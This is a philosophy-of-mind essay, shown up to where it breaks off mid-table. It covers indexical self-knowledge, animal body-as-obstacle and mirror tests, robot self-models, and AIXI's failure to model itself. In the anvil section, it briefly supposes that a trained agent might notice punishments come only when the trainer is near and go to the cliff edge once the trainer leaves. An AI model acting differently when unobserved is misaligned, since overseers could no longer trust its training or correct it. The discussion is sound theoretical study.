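Some philosophers think these examples are nothing new. The logician Gottlob Frege had already noticed that a person can believe that Hesperus, which she sees in the evening, is a planet but Phosphorus, which she sees in the morning, is not, although both are Venus. She isn't being irrational, because she doesn't know she is thinking of one thing in two ways.

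In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the messy shopper is another case of this kind. Torre and Weber quote their version, in which Perry is looking for Clark Kent, to tell him that he is making a mess, and keeps passing Superman. When Perry realises that they are the same man, he stops looking and tells Superman to clean up. His behaviour changes because his beliefs do, just as in the original story, but the new belief doesn't contain "I". Ofra Magidor made a similar argument in 2015 about Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac in another of Perry's stories who reads his own biography in a library without realising it is his. She points out that a reader could likewise finish a book containing every truth about Hesperus and not know whether Phosphorus is a planet.

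Torre and Weber reply that the two kinds of case differ in two important ways. Suppose another shopper, Susan, is watching. She can share all of Perry's thoughts about Clark Kent and Superman and make the same discovery. But if she comes to think "I am making a mess", she is wrong, because the sugar is coming from Perry's cart. The cases also differ in what would clear up the confusion. Someone who learns that a single object is the bright body in both the evening sky and the morning sky can work out that Hesperus is Phosphorus, but Perry can't work out "I am the man in the mirror" from facts of that sort.

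Torre and Weber admit that this second contrast is less clear than it looks. People often identify things by their relation to themselves, as in "the man I met in the shop this morning", so a case like that of Hesperus may need first-person information too. Torre and Weber avoid this difficulty by revising Lewis's story so that each god has found out which one he is. Each god then knows everything, yet only one thinks "I live on the tallest mountain". Frege's puzzle can't account for this difference, because neither god mistakes one thing for two.

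This seems a good answer to the claim that first-person beliefs raise no puzzle of their own, but it doesn't show that an agent needs such beliefs to act.

### Acting without an "I"

Cappelen and Dever deny that an agent has to represent itself in order to act. A review of *The Inessential Indexical* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes their example of a person using a fax machine. Her body needs information about where the buttons are in relation to her fingers, but her beliefs need only represent the buttons and their position in space. Cappelen and Dever suggest that an agent forms many intentions in third-person terms and carries out those that match its *action inventory*, the things it can do. Perry and Susan might both intend that Perry straighten the sack, but only Perry acts on the intention, because only he can move Perry's body.

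The inventory is meant to explain how two people with the same information can act differently. In another of Perry's examples, a bear attacks one of two hikers. Both know who is being attacked, but the victim curls into a ball and the other runs for help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness*, Ninan and Torre raise this kind of case as an objection to explanations that leave out the first person. Cappelen and Dever can reply that the hikers differ in what they are able to do.

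The messy shopper is harder for them to explain. Throughout the chase, Perry wanted the shopper with the torn sack to straighten it, and he was able to do so himself. If an action could match the inventory under any correct description, he should have stopped on the first lap. If the inventory instead lists his actions only under the name "John Perry", he would stop as soon as he learned that John Perry was the shopper with the torn sack. But then the name has a special connection to his hands, and it functions as "I".

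Ruth Millikan had proposed a connection of this kind in 1990. In a revised version of that paper, *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (2021), she agrees with Perry that certain thoughts about oneself are essential, but denies that they are indexical, because indexicals don't give people the information they need to act. Suppose you receive an undated postcard from Barcelona, signed by Alvin, reading "I am leaving for a few days in Rome". You know that "I" refers to Alvin because he wrote the card, but that doesn't help you find him. Conversely, a prisoner who learns that the catch on his cell door is under his left index finger needs only to know how to press down with that finger.

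Millikan holds that a thought about oneself is special because it is connected to know-how. She labels her own "@RM", and it represents the one person whose behaviour she knows how to affect directly. She could also have an ordinary mental name for Ruth Millikan without realising that it referred to her, and that name would not guide her actions.

In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) says that many of his critics misread him, and that he meant indexicals are essential for conveying certain information. In his example, Jane tells her office-mate Fred that her meeting starts at noon, then looks at her watch, says "the meeting starts now" and dashes off. Both sentences refer to the same time, but Fred can learn why she is leaving only from the second. It doesn't follow that Jane has an inner word for "now". Perry also doesn't think that perception and action require an inner "I".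 A man in a bar who sees a full mug in front of him can reach out and drink from it without labelling the information as being about himself, because his eyes and his hand are parts of the same body.

Read this way, Perry's position is close to Millikan's, since both think that a belief's connection to action matters more than the word that expresses it. De Ponte, who sides with Perry, adds in *Demystifying the Myth* that Perry treated indexicals as part of what needs explaining, not as the explanation. In *For Their Eyes Only*, Calado Barbosa and Perini-Santos (2022) also distinguish being ready to act from being ready to say "I". A lone shopper can straighten his sack in silence. If he exclaims "I'm making a mess!", he may be trying to save face with anyone who saw him. Whether a robot prints "I" therefore doesn't show whether it can identify itself.

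### "We" in place of "I"

If what matters is the connection to action, concepts other than "I" may also provide it. Roelofs argues in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge* that agents who are connected closely enough could act rationally while thinking only in terms of "we". The main example is Alfie and Bettie, a couple living a century from now, who have linked their brains with implants and no longer keep track of which of them is which. Roelofs considers four things that philosophers have thought only "I" can do.

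The first is to let people know what they are doing. If Alfie is asked why he did something and says "I didn't know I was doing that", he probably didn't do it intentionally. But he might add that whoever was doing it had a particular purpose. He then knows the reason for the action without knowing who carried it out.

The second is to connect facts about the world with action, which is where the messy shopper had trouble. Suppose Alfie's trousers are on fire and Bettie concludes "let's take these trousers off". She can't decide to warn Alfie, because she doesn't know that he is somebody else, so her conclusion has to move his arms as directly as it would move her own. Roelofs calls this "motor vulnerability" and thinks it possible in principle, since electrodes in the brain can already move a patient's arm and brain activity can control an artificial limb.

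Tyler Burge has argued that people also need "I" to understand their own reasoning. Someone who finds a mistake in her own beliefs can change her mind, but if she finds one in someone else's, she has to persuade them. "I" marks this difference. For "we" to mark it, Alfie and Bettie would have to share their evidence automatically and be able to revise each other's beliefs directly. They could still disagree, much as one person can be undecided between two views.

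Finally, people may need to know who they are to know what they have reason to do, such as which promises to keep. This problem doesn't arise if everyone has the same ultimate reasons, as classical utilitarians believe. To avoid it otherwise, Alfie and Bettie would have to care equally about each other's welfare and allow each other to make promises for both. Roelofs is less sure whether agents that had never used "I" could reach such an agreement. Two artificial agents, Alphex and Betex, might each promise to honour whatever Alphex promises on Betex's behalf. Alphex's promise would be empty, and neither agent would know whether its own promise was the empty one. Roelofs suggests that they could repeat these imperfect promises until they became fully binding. This is the weakest part of the argument, but it matters little here, because an agent can notice that it is frustrating a goal without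 working out whose promises it must keep.

Carol Rovane's work suggests an objection to the whole idea. She distinguishes agents by their *rational points of view*, the sets of thoughts and commitments that each tries to make consistent. Alfie and Bettie now share their evidence, reasons and available actions, so they seem to have become one agent with two bodies, whose "we" means "I". Roelofs replies that the connections within each brain would probably still be faster and more reliable than those between the two brains. Alfie might jump to a conclusion while Bettie was still checking, and they might even struggle for control of the same arm. Describing them as two agents within a larger one would help explain such conflicts.

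Roelofs accepts that the larger agent would be using "we" to mean "I", and doesn't challenge the view that every agent needs a simpler form of self-representation. On this argument, the agent still has to link the harm to itself, but that self can include more than one body. Suppose Alfie and Bettie are each pushing a cart around the supermarket. While they believe only that some shopper is making a mess, they keep following the sugar, but the belief "we are making a mess" is enough to make them stop and check both carts, even if neither knows which cart is whose.

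### What the robot has to represent

The floor-cleaning robot's controller is wired only to its own wheels and pump, so when it decides to turn left, this robot turns. Its camera is fixed to the same body, so "wet patch two metres ahead" gives the distance from the machine that is about to move. Like the man in the bar, the robot needs no symbol for itself. This is also why it could learn by trial and error without a self-model. It compares only records of its own options, so it never has to work out which machine acted.

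Morgan argues that beliefs about the present time make a better case for essential indexicals than beliefs about oneself do. The robot example suggests one reason. An engineer can permanently connect the controller to the right wheels, but the right time to leave the dock keeps changing, so the robot has to keep checking its clock.

Now suppose the building's computer sends every robot the message, "Unit 7 has a cracked tank and is leaving a trail of water on the third floor." This robot is Unit 7. Its world model has an entry for Unit 7, and its controller drives Unit 7's wheels, but nothing connects the two. If its job includes helping faulty machines, it may follow the trail to find Unit 7, leaking more water as it goes. In *The Essential Non-Indexical*, Salje imagines a third god who can't identify itself with anything it thinks of in non-indexical terms. The robot has the same problem.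 Its wiring is enough for it to act, but isn't part of its world model, so the robot can't use it to work out which machine in the model it is.

An engineer could fix this without giving the robot any representation of the fact that it is Unit 7. She could program it to return to its dock whenever a message says that Unit 7 is leaking. That rule would fail if somebody reported "the machine with the blue lid", or if a ceiling camera showed a dripping robot with no number visible. She could add rules for these cases, but she couldn't foresee every case.

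To deal with new descriptions, the robot needs an entry in its world model for whatever its commands move, and must be able to match it to other entries, such as "Unit 7" or "the machine with the blue lid". Millikan's @RM has this role. The entry doesn't have to be indexical. In *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts?*, Ball argues that thinkers whose minds work by computation can't have indexical thoughts of the kind that would explain Perry's examples. He thinks human minds probably work by computation too, so if he is right, the robot is at no special disadvantage.

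The robot could find out by experiment which robot in the ceiling cameras' pictures is itself. Suppose it decides at random each minute whether to move or stand still, and compares its commands with the pictures. If another robot moves independently and stands still half the time, the chance that it matches the commands for ten minutes in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, about one in a thousand. The robot would learn less from watching the usual rounds, because several robots might leave their docks at nine. Roelofs notes that many cognitive psychologists think people's sense of controlling an action depends on a similar comparison between what they perceive and what their motor commands led them to expect. Body-awareness experiments test related abilities in animals and robots. A language model that reads a record of its own output would also have to work out that the output was its own.

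The robot would have a minimal self-model if it had a symbol for whatever its commands move, connected both to those commands and to third-person descriptions. It could then infer that Unit 7 is leaking, that Unit 7 is the machine its commands move, and that returning to the dock would therefore stop the trail. It needs a way of planning to do this, but it doesn't need to represent its own goals or assess its own reasoning. The robot needs a minimal self-model when it receives a description of some machine and has to discover that it is the machine described.

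A reflective self-model would not have been enough for Perry to recognise that he was the messy shopper, because he had one throughout the chase. While pushing the leaking sack around the counter, he could have said what he was trying to do, explained his plan for catching the shopper and considered whether it was a good one.

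## How animals and robots register that their own body is in the way

The floor-cleaning robot can find out which machine it is by checking which one moves when it sends a command. It also has to work out which of the changes it observes it caused. When the picture in its camera shifts, either the robot has moved or something in the room has, and the robot often can't tell which from the picture alone. Animals with eyes have the same problem. An agent that confuses the changes it causes with other changes is unlikely to notice that it is causing harm.

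### Subtracting one's own movements

One solution is to keep a copy of each motor command, which biologists call an *efference copy*. Suppose the robot turns 10 degrees to the left with a chair in view:

1. The controller sends the command to the wheels.
2. It also sends a copy of the command to a predictor.
3. The predictor calculates that everything in the picture should shift 10 degrees to the right.
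4. The robot compares this prediction with the camera's picture. Most of the room has shifted by 10 degrees, but the chair has shifted by 12.
5. The robot subtracts the prediction and attributes the remaining 2 degrees to the world. Somebody has moved the chair.

Let u be the turn commanded, k the shift in the picture that each degree of command really produces, and w any shift that comes from the world. The camera then records ku + w. The predictor uses its own estimate of k, written k̂, so the remainder is

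(ku + w) − k̂u = w + (k − k̂)u

If the estimate is right, only w is left. But if a worn wheel turns the robot by 8 degrees when the command is for 10, the whole picture shifts 2 degrees less than predicted. A robot that relies on its predictor will attribute that difference to the room turning rather than to a mistake about its own body.

Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt produced an extreme version of this mistake in experiments described in 1950. They fixed a hoverfly's head upside down, which reversed the direction in which the fly saw its surroundings move. The fly then circled repeatedly. In the formula, k had changed sign while k̂ had not, so each turn left a remainder twice the size of the turn. The fly saw what it would have seen if it had been pushed the other way, and it corrected by turning further. If the fly had ignored visual motion during its own movements, the position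 of its head would have made no difference. The fly kept spinning because it was trying to hold a steady course, which makes this a self-defeating action in an animal not usually credited with a reflective self-model.

In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) had a humanoid robot learn in front of a mirror how its arm commands changed what it saw. The robot could then tell its reflection from another robot of the same kind by checking whether the movement it saw matched the movement it predicted. By about three months, human babies can make a similar comparison and detect a mismatch between the movements they feel and the movements they see.

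An agent can do all this by predicting how its commands will affect its senses and subtracting that prediction from what it senses. It doesn't have to represent its goals or anything else about itself. But an agent's body can also cause harm by where it is, even when it isn't moving. If a person tries to pick up a rug while standing on it, their weight holds the rug down. They issued no command to stand in the way, so there is no predicted effect to subtract.

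### Children on a mat

The psychologist Jean Piaget watched his 18-month-old daughter tug at a rag she was standing on, apparently without understanding that her own weight held it down. Soon afterwards she learned to step off first. Later researchers turned the observation into the *body-as-obstacle test*. *Cultural differences in self-recognition* (Ross, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2017) reviews the test's history. In Moore and colleagues' 2007 version, a child had to push a toy shopping trolley to her mother. A mat was fixed to the trolley's axle, and the child started on the mat, so the trolley wouldn't roll until she got off.

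Significantly more 21-month-olds than 15-month-olds saw the need to step off the mat. In the most useful control, a heavy object on the mat replaced the child's weight, and the two age groups did equally well. The older children had therefore become better at dealing with their own body as an obstacle, rather than with obstacles in general.

The change is gradual. *Hooded Crows (Corvus cornix) May Be Aware of Their Own Body Size* (Khvatov, Smirnova and colleagues, 2021) describes another study in which 18-month-olds solved this kind of task only after one or more failed attempts. Children aged 22 to 26 months made far fewer errors, and some stepped off on the first try. A child who succeeds after several failures may have learned by trial and error, as the table-keeping robot does, so the first attempt is the most informative.

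### Elephants and dogs

Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, adapted the test for 12 Asian elephants in Thailand. An elephant walked onto a rubber mat, picked up a stick and tried to pass it to an experimenter in front. In the test condition, a rope tied the stick to the mat, so the elephant had to get off before it could hand the stick over. Each elephant had 48 trials in this condition and 48 in each of two controls. In one control, the stick was not tied to the mat. In the other, an experimenter tugged the mat while the elephant passed some flip-flops from one side to the other, which it could do without moving its feet.

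In *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle*, Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2021) used a similar setup with pet dogs that already knew how to hand things to their owners. Unlike the elephant study, theirs included a control in which a hook fixed the toy to the ground just beyond the mat. The dog couldn't lift this toy either, but getting off the mat wouldn't help.

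| How often the animal got off the mat | Elephants (average per animal) | Dogs (first trial) |
|---|---|---|
| Object tied to the mat | 42.33 of 48 trials | 27 of 32 dogs |
| Object free | 3.25 of 48 trials | 5 of 49 dogs |
| Object fixed to the ground | Not tested | 14 of 32 dogs |
| Person tugs the mat | 12.08 of 48 trials | 5 of 49 dogs |

These figures leave little doubt that both species get off the mat mainly when they need to, but why they do so is less clear. An animal might step off because it dislikes feeling the mat move under its feet, and then discover that the object now comes freely. It might also try one thing after another until something works.

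The tugging control addresses the first possibility, but only partly for the elephants, because they left the mat in a quarter of those trials and in more than a third (4.4 of 12) in the first session. Dale and Plotnik also admit that a person can't pull as hard as an elephant. When Lenkei and colleagues used six tugs to lift the dogs' front paws slightly, only five dogs left. They excluded those five from the rest of the experiment, so discomfort is a less likely explanation for the dogs that remained.

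Lenkei and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion from this control that dogs may represent their own actions and separate the effects from other events, which an efference copy would make possible. The mat's movement felt almost the same whether the dog or the experimenter caused it, but the dogs left only when they had caused it themselves. However, nobody had asked the dog to fetch anything during the tugging, so it had less reason to leave the mat. A better comparison would fix the toy to the ground and have someone tug the mat each time the dog pulled on the toy. The dog would then feel the mat move whenever it pulled, although its body wasn't the obstacle. If it stayed on the mat, discomfort and the mere timing of the movement would both be poor explanations of its success in the original test.

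Trial and error is hard to rule out because a single trial leaves time for several attempts. Six of the 12 elephants succeeded in their first trial, but a trial could last a minute and the elephants tugged about 11 times a minute. The dogs had up to 30 seconds, and every dog tried to take hold of the toy at least once in each trial, so they had some chance to learn from a failed pull before they moved.

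How the dogs left the mat is better evidence than how many left. When the toy was tied to the mat, they more often walked off with it still in their mouths, and many then tried to give it to their owners with the mat attached. Getting off therefore seems to have been part of fetching the toy. When the toy was fixed to the ground, they tended to let go before leaving, which suggests that they had given up. The elephants didn't develop a general habit of getting off the mat. Eight of them took the test before the control with the free stick, and in that control they left the mat in fewer than 4 of 48 trials on average.

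Neither study repeated the heavy-object control used with children. Dale and Plotnik couldn't find anything heavy enough to be an obstacle to an elephant. Without this control, we can't tell whether the animals know something about their own weight or follow a rule of clearing things off mats, including themselves, since either would be enough to solve the problem. At a minimum, an animal needs to register that its body's position on the mat keeps the mat from moving.

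### Bodies that are too big or too heavy

An animal can also fail to reach its goal by misjudging its size. Khvatov and colleagues gave hooded crows a choice of three holes leading to food, only one of which they could fit through. That hole had the smallest area, so a crow that preferred big holes would choose wrongly. Three of the five crows chose the passable hole on their first attempt more often than chance.

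Starić, Arnauer and colleagues (*Influence of agility training on body-size and object solidity perception*, 2026) had pet dogs choose between two openings. Earlier researchers had offered dogs a single opening and timed their approach, but that time might instead measure how keen a dog was to reach its owner. With two openings, the dogs still judged their size correctly, though the results for body shape were less clear. Dogs trained for agility competitions judged shape better than untrained dogs, so experience seems to improve this kind of body model.

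Starić and colleagues also describe two cases in which animals lacked knowledge they needed. Crayfish raised in small shelters overestimate their size and therefore their chances in a fight. They have a false belief, or something that works like one, about themselves rather than about their opponent. In the second case, 25 rats had to cross one of three bridges to reach food, and two of the bridges tipped under a rat's weight. Eight rats learned to tap a bridge with their paws before stepping on it, twelve gave up after a few falls, and five kept trying without finding a way to tell the bridges apart. Those five may still have understood that their weight tipped some of the bridges.

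### Recognising oneself in a mirror

The best-known test of self-recognition is the *mirror test*, which Gordon Gallup introduced with chimpanzees in 1970. An experimenter secretly puts a mark on the subject's face and provides a mirror. The subject passes if it uses the mirror to find and touch the mark. Most children in Western countries pass by the age of two, at about the time they learn to step off the mat. In Moore's study, children's results on the mat and mirror tests were only moderately correlated, and the version with the heavy object didn't correlate with the mirror test.

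Dogs have not passed the mirror test, so Lenkei and colleagues take their result as the first indication that an animal can recognise its body as an obstacle without being able to recognise its reflection. They suggest that a test using smell or sound would suit dogs better, so the failure may reflect the mirror test's reliance on vision more than a lack of self-knowledge. An Asian elephant has passed the mirror test, but nobody has yet found in animals the correlation between the mirror and body-as-obstacle tests that Moore found in children.

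Vanhooland, Mager and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees and Gorillas in Two Self‐Awareness Tasks*, looked for self-recognition in 15 chimpanzees and 11 gorillas at a Dutch zoo. They gave the apes small hand mirrors for two weeks. On 27 occasions, an ape touched or groomed itself while looking into a mirror, and two chimpanzees accounted for 26 of these. One of them, Erika, used her mirror to inspect an abscess on her nose. The researchers didn't count the remaining occasion, a brief one involving a gorilla, as self-recognition.

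In the body-as-obstacle test, the apes had to lift the lid of a wooden box to get the food inside. When the box was on top of a pole, they had to climb onto the box to reach the lid, then move aside so that the lid could open. Chimpanzees succeeded in 98.3% of their attempts on average, and gorillas in 96.7%. When the box hung from ropes, the apes seem to have avoided blocking the lid with their bodies. They spent less time sitting on this box than on a similar one with holes instead of a lid, even though the top was a steadier seat than the ropes.

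An ape's success with the box was unrelated to its behaviour with the mirror, but this shows little because almost every ape did well with the box and almost none recognised itself, which left hardly any variation to correlate. The high success rates are also less impressive because the apes had practised with the same box on the ground, could watch each other, and could feel the lid push against them. The failed attempts included some in which a different ape was sitting on the lid. Counting these separately would have been informative, since an ape that moves its own body off the lid but keeps trying to open it when another ape is sitting there would know something about itself that it doesn't know about others.

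Vanhooland and colleagues consider the possibility that the task requires only a *body schema*, which guides movement and can work unconsciously, and not a *body image*, which is knowledge about one's body that one can reflect on. Knowing roughly how wide or heavy one is helps almost any animal that moves, so a body schema is probably very common. It also seems safer to read the mat experiments as requiring only a body schema. Even on that reading, the animal stops doing something that was frustrating its goal, for a reason connected with its own body, so the achievement isn't trivial.

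The mirror test may miss self-recognition in some children. Broesch, Callaghan and colleagues (2011), in *Cultural Variations in Children's Mirror Self-Recognition*, found that most of 82 Kenyan children aged 18 months to six years did not spontaneously reach for the mark. Six-year-olds almost certainly know who they are. Broesch and colleagues suggest that children brought up to be compliant may leave the mark alone because they assume the experimenter meant to put it there.

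Ross and colleagues gave the mirror test and the mat test to infants of 15 to 18 months in three countries. According to the British Psychological Society, they studied 33 mother-child pairs in rural Zambia, 31 in Dundee and 22 in Istanbul. The Scottish infants did best on the mirror test, and the Zambian infants did best at getting off the mat. The Turkish infants did about as well as the Zambians on the mat test and better than them on the mirror test. Infants whose mothers talked to them more were more likely to pass the mirror test and less likely to pass the mat test. These differences suggest that the two tests don't measure a single sense of self.

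Practice may explain part of the difference. In a study described in UT Austin's *First Recognition of Self in the Mirror Is Spurred by Touch*, small vibrating discs prompted toddlers to touch their own faces, starting at around 14 months. These toddlers recognised themselves in a mirror earlier than others did.

Mirror recognition matters when an agent sees the evidence of harm in an outside view of itself. It would have helped the messy shopper, who saw a man with a leaking sack and didn't realise he was looking at himself. A dog on a mat feels the evidence in its jaws and paws, so it doesn't need to know what it looks like.

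### Robots that model their own bodies

Engineers can decide what goes into a robot's self-model, so they don't have to infer its contents from behaviour. In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006) built a four-legged robot that had to discover how its parts fitted together. It made a movement, measured how its body tilted, and generated several models of its body that could explain the tilt. It then chose a movement for which those models predicted different results, so that the next measurement would rule some of them out. After several rounds, the robot used its best model to work out a way of walking.

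The researchers then removed part of one leg. The robot's movements no longer matched its model's predictions, so it repeated the procedure, arrived at a model with a shorter leg and found a new gait to suit. Without this revision, it would have kept using a gait designed for the intact leg. The robot attributed the remainder in the earlier formula to an error in k̂, whereas the hoverfly attributed it to an external cause.

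The floor-cleaning robot could look for its leak in the same way. A model with an intact tank and a model with a cracked one predict almost the same behavior, but they predict different weights for the robot after it drives for ten minutes with the pump off. If its dock had a scale, the robot could find out which model is right in one outing. However, its candidate models would have to include one with a cracked tank, and a designer who thought only of bent wheels would have left that model out.

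Later robots have needed less prior information about their bodies. In *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2025) had robots learn a model of their shape and movement from short videos of themselves in motion. The robots could use the model to plan movements. They could also detect damage when the camera's view differed from the model's prediction, and adjust. The model predicts only which parts of space the body will occupy after a given command.

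Alan Winfield and colleagues gave each of several small wheeled robots a simulator of itself, its surroundings and nearby robots. About twice a second, the robot simulated each of its possible next moves, and a separate rule ranked the outcomes by safety. In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu described a robot that used this system to steer around a hole in the floor. It would also leave its path to intercept a second robot, standing in for a person, that was about to drive into the hole.

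This robot predicted harm to itself without experiencing it first, which no trial-and-error learner can do. Its self-model consisted of its position, size and way of moving. The goal was in the ranking rule, outside the simulation. The robot did not represent that rule or its own reasoning, and neither it nor Bongard's and Hu's robots needed to.

When two stand-ins headed for the hole at once, the rescuer had time to save one of them, but in 14 of 33 trials it saved neither. It made a new choice at every step, and as the two moved, it kept turning from one towards the other until it was too late to save either. Each choice looked best in the simulation, which included the rescuer's next move but not its later switch to the other stand-in.

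## Agents whose world model leaves them out

Alan Winfield's robot could predict its own fall into a hole because its simulator included its body. *AIXI*, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the best-known theoretical model of a perfectly intelligent agent, and it starts with no representation of itself. No computer could run it, but theorists use it as a standard for judging real agents. AIXI can learn any regularity that a computer program could produce, so if general intelligence were enough to recognise self-inflicted harm, AIXI should recognise it.

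### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step t, AIXI takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. It doesn't know what sort of world is producing the percepts, so it considers every program that could be. Each program p reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. AIXI gives it the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so AIXI favours simple worlds. The weight of a whole series of percepts, given a series of actions, is

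ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every p for which U(p, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ

Here U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. It must print each percept before it reads any later action. AIXI's choice at step t is then

aₜ = arg maxₐₜ Σₑₜ … maxₐₘ Σₑₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

The formula is easier to read from right to left. The weight ξ measures how plausible a series of percepts is, and the bracket adds up the rewards in that series from now until the last step that counts, m. Each Σ sums over the possible percepts, and each "max" assumes that the agent will make the best choice at that step. The "arg max" selects the action with the highest total. Past actions and percepts are fixed, so any program that would have printed a different past no longer counts.

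Suppose only two programs match everything the floor-cleaning robot has seen. In one, which is 10 bits long, mopping keeps the floor dry and staying in the dock leaves it wet. In the other, which is 13 bits long, the tank leaks, so mopping wets the floor and staying in the dock keeps it dry. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight of the longer one, or 8/9 of the total. With one step to go and one point for a dry floor, mopping has an expected value of 8/9 of a point and staying in the dock has 1/9, so the robot mops. If the floor gets wet, the shorter program no longer matches what the robot has seen, and the robot stays in the dock next time. Realistic programs would be much longer, but only the difference in length affects this calculation.

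AIXI can therefore learn how outcomes depend on its actions and predict what would happen if it acted differently. The only information it needs about itself for this is a record of its actions.

### What the programs leave out

The programs in the sum receive the agent's actions but don't produce them. The "max" operations, which are outside every program, choose the actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating her. An agent whose model treats it as outside the world is called a *Cartesian agent*, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. Real agents are *embedded*, meaning they are part of the world they act on and it can change them.

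Every world AIXI considers is a program, and AIXI can't add itself to the list because it isn't one. To calculate the sum exactly, it would have to know which of infinitely many programs will eventually print the right percepts, and no program can work that out in general. Hutter also defined a computable version, which considers only programs up to a certain length l that take at most t units of time per step. But this version itself takes about t × 2^l units per step, so it is far too slow to be on its own list. With a length limit of 1,000 bits, it would need more than 10³⁰⁰ units per step.

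AIXI can learn about its body, for example that one of its commands raises a metal arm and that the arm belongs to a machine with a cracked tank. It would then have connected its commands to a machine, which the robot called Unit 7 had not done when it set off to look for itself. But no program on AIXI's list describes a world in which a computer inside that machine chooses AIXI's actions.

### Dropping the anvil

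The AI-safety writer Rob Bensinger has argued that this omission could lead AIXI to drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. AIXI's hypotheses are about which percepts come next. When it considers the anvil, it predicts what it will see and how much reward it will get afterwards.
2. A program that matches the past and then stops when the anvil lands needs extra instructions, so it is longer than one that matches the past and carries on. AIXI has never experienced an ending that would favour the longer program.
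3. More information about its hardware won't help. AIXI may learn that the anvil would flatten a certain computer, but it can't consider the hypothesis that its own choosing depends on that computer.
4. AIXI therefore has no reason to treat the anvil as the end of everything it might do or experience.

People haven't experienced death either, but they see others die and conclude that the same will happen to them. They can do this because they regard themselves as one person among many. Bensinger thinks AIXI can't reason in this way. To AIXI, the idea that the anvil will end all its percepts is as odd as the idea that making toast will end the universe, and experiencing minor injuries wouldn't make the anvil idea much more likely.

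The second step may not hold, because which program is simpler depends on what the agent has already seen. Suppose the robot's camera has gone dark every time someone unplugged its cable. A short program that describes cables and cameras will then predict darkness when the anvil crushes the camera. A program that predicts a clear picture needs an exception for anvils, and if stating the exception takes 20 bits, that program's weight is about a million times smaller than the first one's. If the darkness comes with no reward forever, AIXI has as much reason to avoid it as to avoid an end to percepts, though the two aren't quite the same.

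Defenders of AIXI also reply that its trainers could teach it to avoid danger as parents teach children, by punishing it a little whenever it approaches a cliff. Bensinger answers that a good learner may also notice that the punishments come only when the trainer's hand is near the button. It might then go to the edge as soon as the trainer leaves, or jump to find out whether there is a large reward at the bottom. Training may work, depending on which explanation of the punishments the agent finds simplest. Even then, it only teaches the agent to avoid danger, which the fifteen-minute limit on the robot's outings also achieved.

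Any learner can die before it learns, as the programs that walked into the water on the island did. This reply explains why a newly built AIXI might drop an anvil, and why that wouldn't be evidence of a special defect. It doesn't address Bensinger's claim that AIXI would still lack the relevant hypothesis after a lifetime of watching anvils crush computers.

Others point out that people avoided cliffs long before anyone knew what brains do, and that many people who believe in an immaterial soul still avoid them. This is a good counterexample to the idea that an agent must understand its mind as a physical process in order to protect itself. But pain and inherited fears also protect people, and a person who believes in souls can come to believe that her mind is physical, while AIXI can't because none of its hypotheses include that possibility.

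A researcher who discussed the anvil problem with Hutter reports that he doesn't expect it to matter in practice. In his view, an agent with a camera will see its own hand holding a pen, read what it has written, and form a model of its hardware from what it observes. The model might leave out the part that produces and stores the agent's actions, which is the part Bensinger says is missing. His view seems right about the body, and a model of the body may be enough for the agent to avoid anvils.

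The replies therefore refute the prediction that AIXI is bound to destroy itself, but they don't show that it could understand what destroying itself would mean. This matters in practice when an action affects the agent's later choices. Suppose a robot that plans as AIXI does can sell half of its memory. Because its formula has a "max" at every later step, the robot would evaluate the sale as if it would still choose as well as before. The same mistake led the Q-learning agent to drink the whisky.

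AIXI can sometimes avoid this problem by treating a change to itself as a change in the world. One of its defenders gives the example of a change that makes the command for the left arm move the right arm. AIXI can learn this because a world that responds that way is just another program. In the same way, it could learn that its wheels don't respond to its commands after a sale of memory. As with the whisky, a lot depends on whether the agent's model treats the change as happening to the world or to the agent. Formal work on self-modification calls agents "ignorant" if they don't foresee such changes in their own choices and "realistic" if they do.

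### Death as missing probability

Some of AIXI's programs stop printing, or run for ever without printing another percept. The probabilities of all the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1, and mathematicians call a distribution with this property a *semimeasure*. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If h is the history so far, a is an action and ν is the agent's model, the chance of death at the next step is

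L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a)

For example, a robot might expect that after it drops the anvil, it will see darkness with probability 0.2 and an ordinary picture with probability 0.1. The missing 0.7 is its estimate of the chance that it will receive no next percept. AIXI chooses an action only after receiving a percept, so if no percept comes, it never acts again.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent maximising value treats death exactly as it would treat an inescapable state where every reward is zero, because the percepts it misses after death add nothing to its expected reward. They conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly.

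The zero has an odd consequence. Suppose the robot has a discount factor of 0.99 and three options. It can stay in the dock and earn 0.4 points per minute. It can take a risky route that kills it at once with probability 0.6 but earns 0.9 points per minute if it survives. Or it can drop the anvil and die at once. Now suppose the designer subtracts one point from every minute's reward.

| Option | Value with the original rewards | Value after subtracting 1 from every reward |
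|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dock | 0.4 ÷ 0.01 = 40 | −0.6 ÷ 0.01 = −60 |
| Take the risky route | 0.4 × (0.9 ÷ 0.01) = 36 | 0.4 × (−0.1 ÷ 0.01) = −4 |
| Drop the anvil | 0 | 0 |

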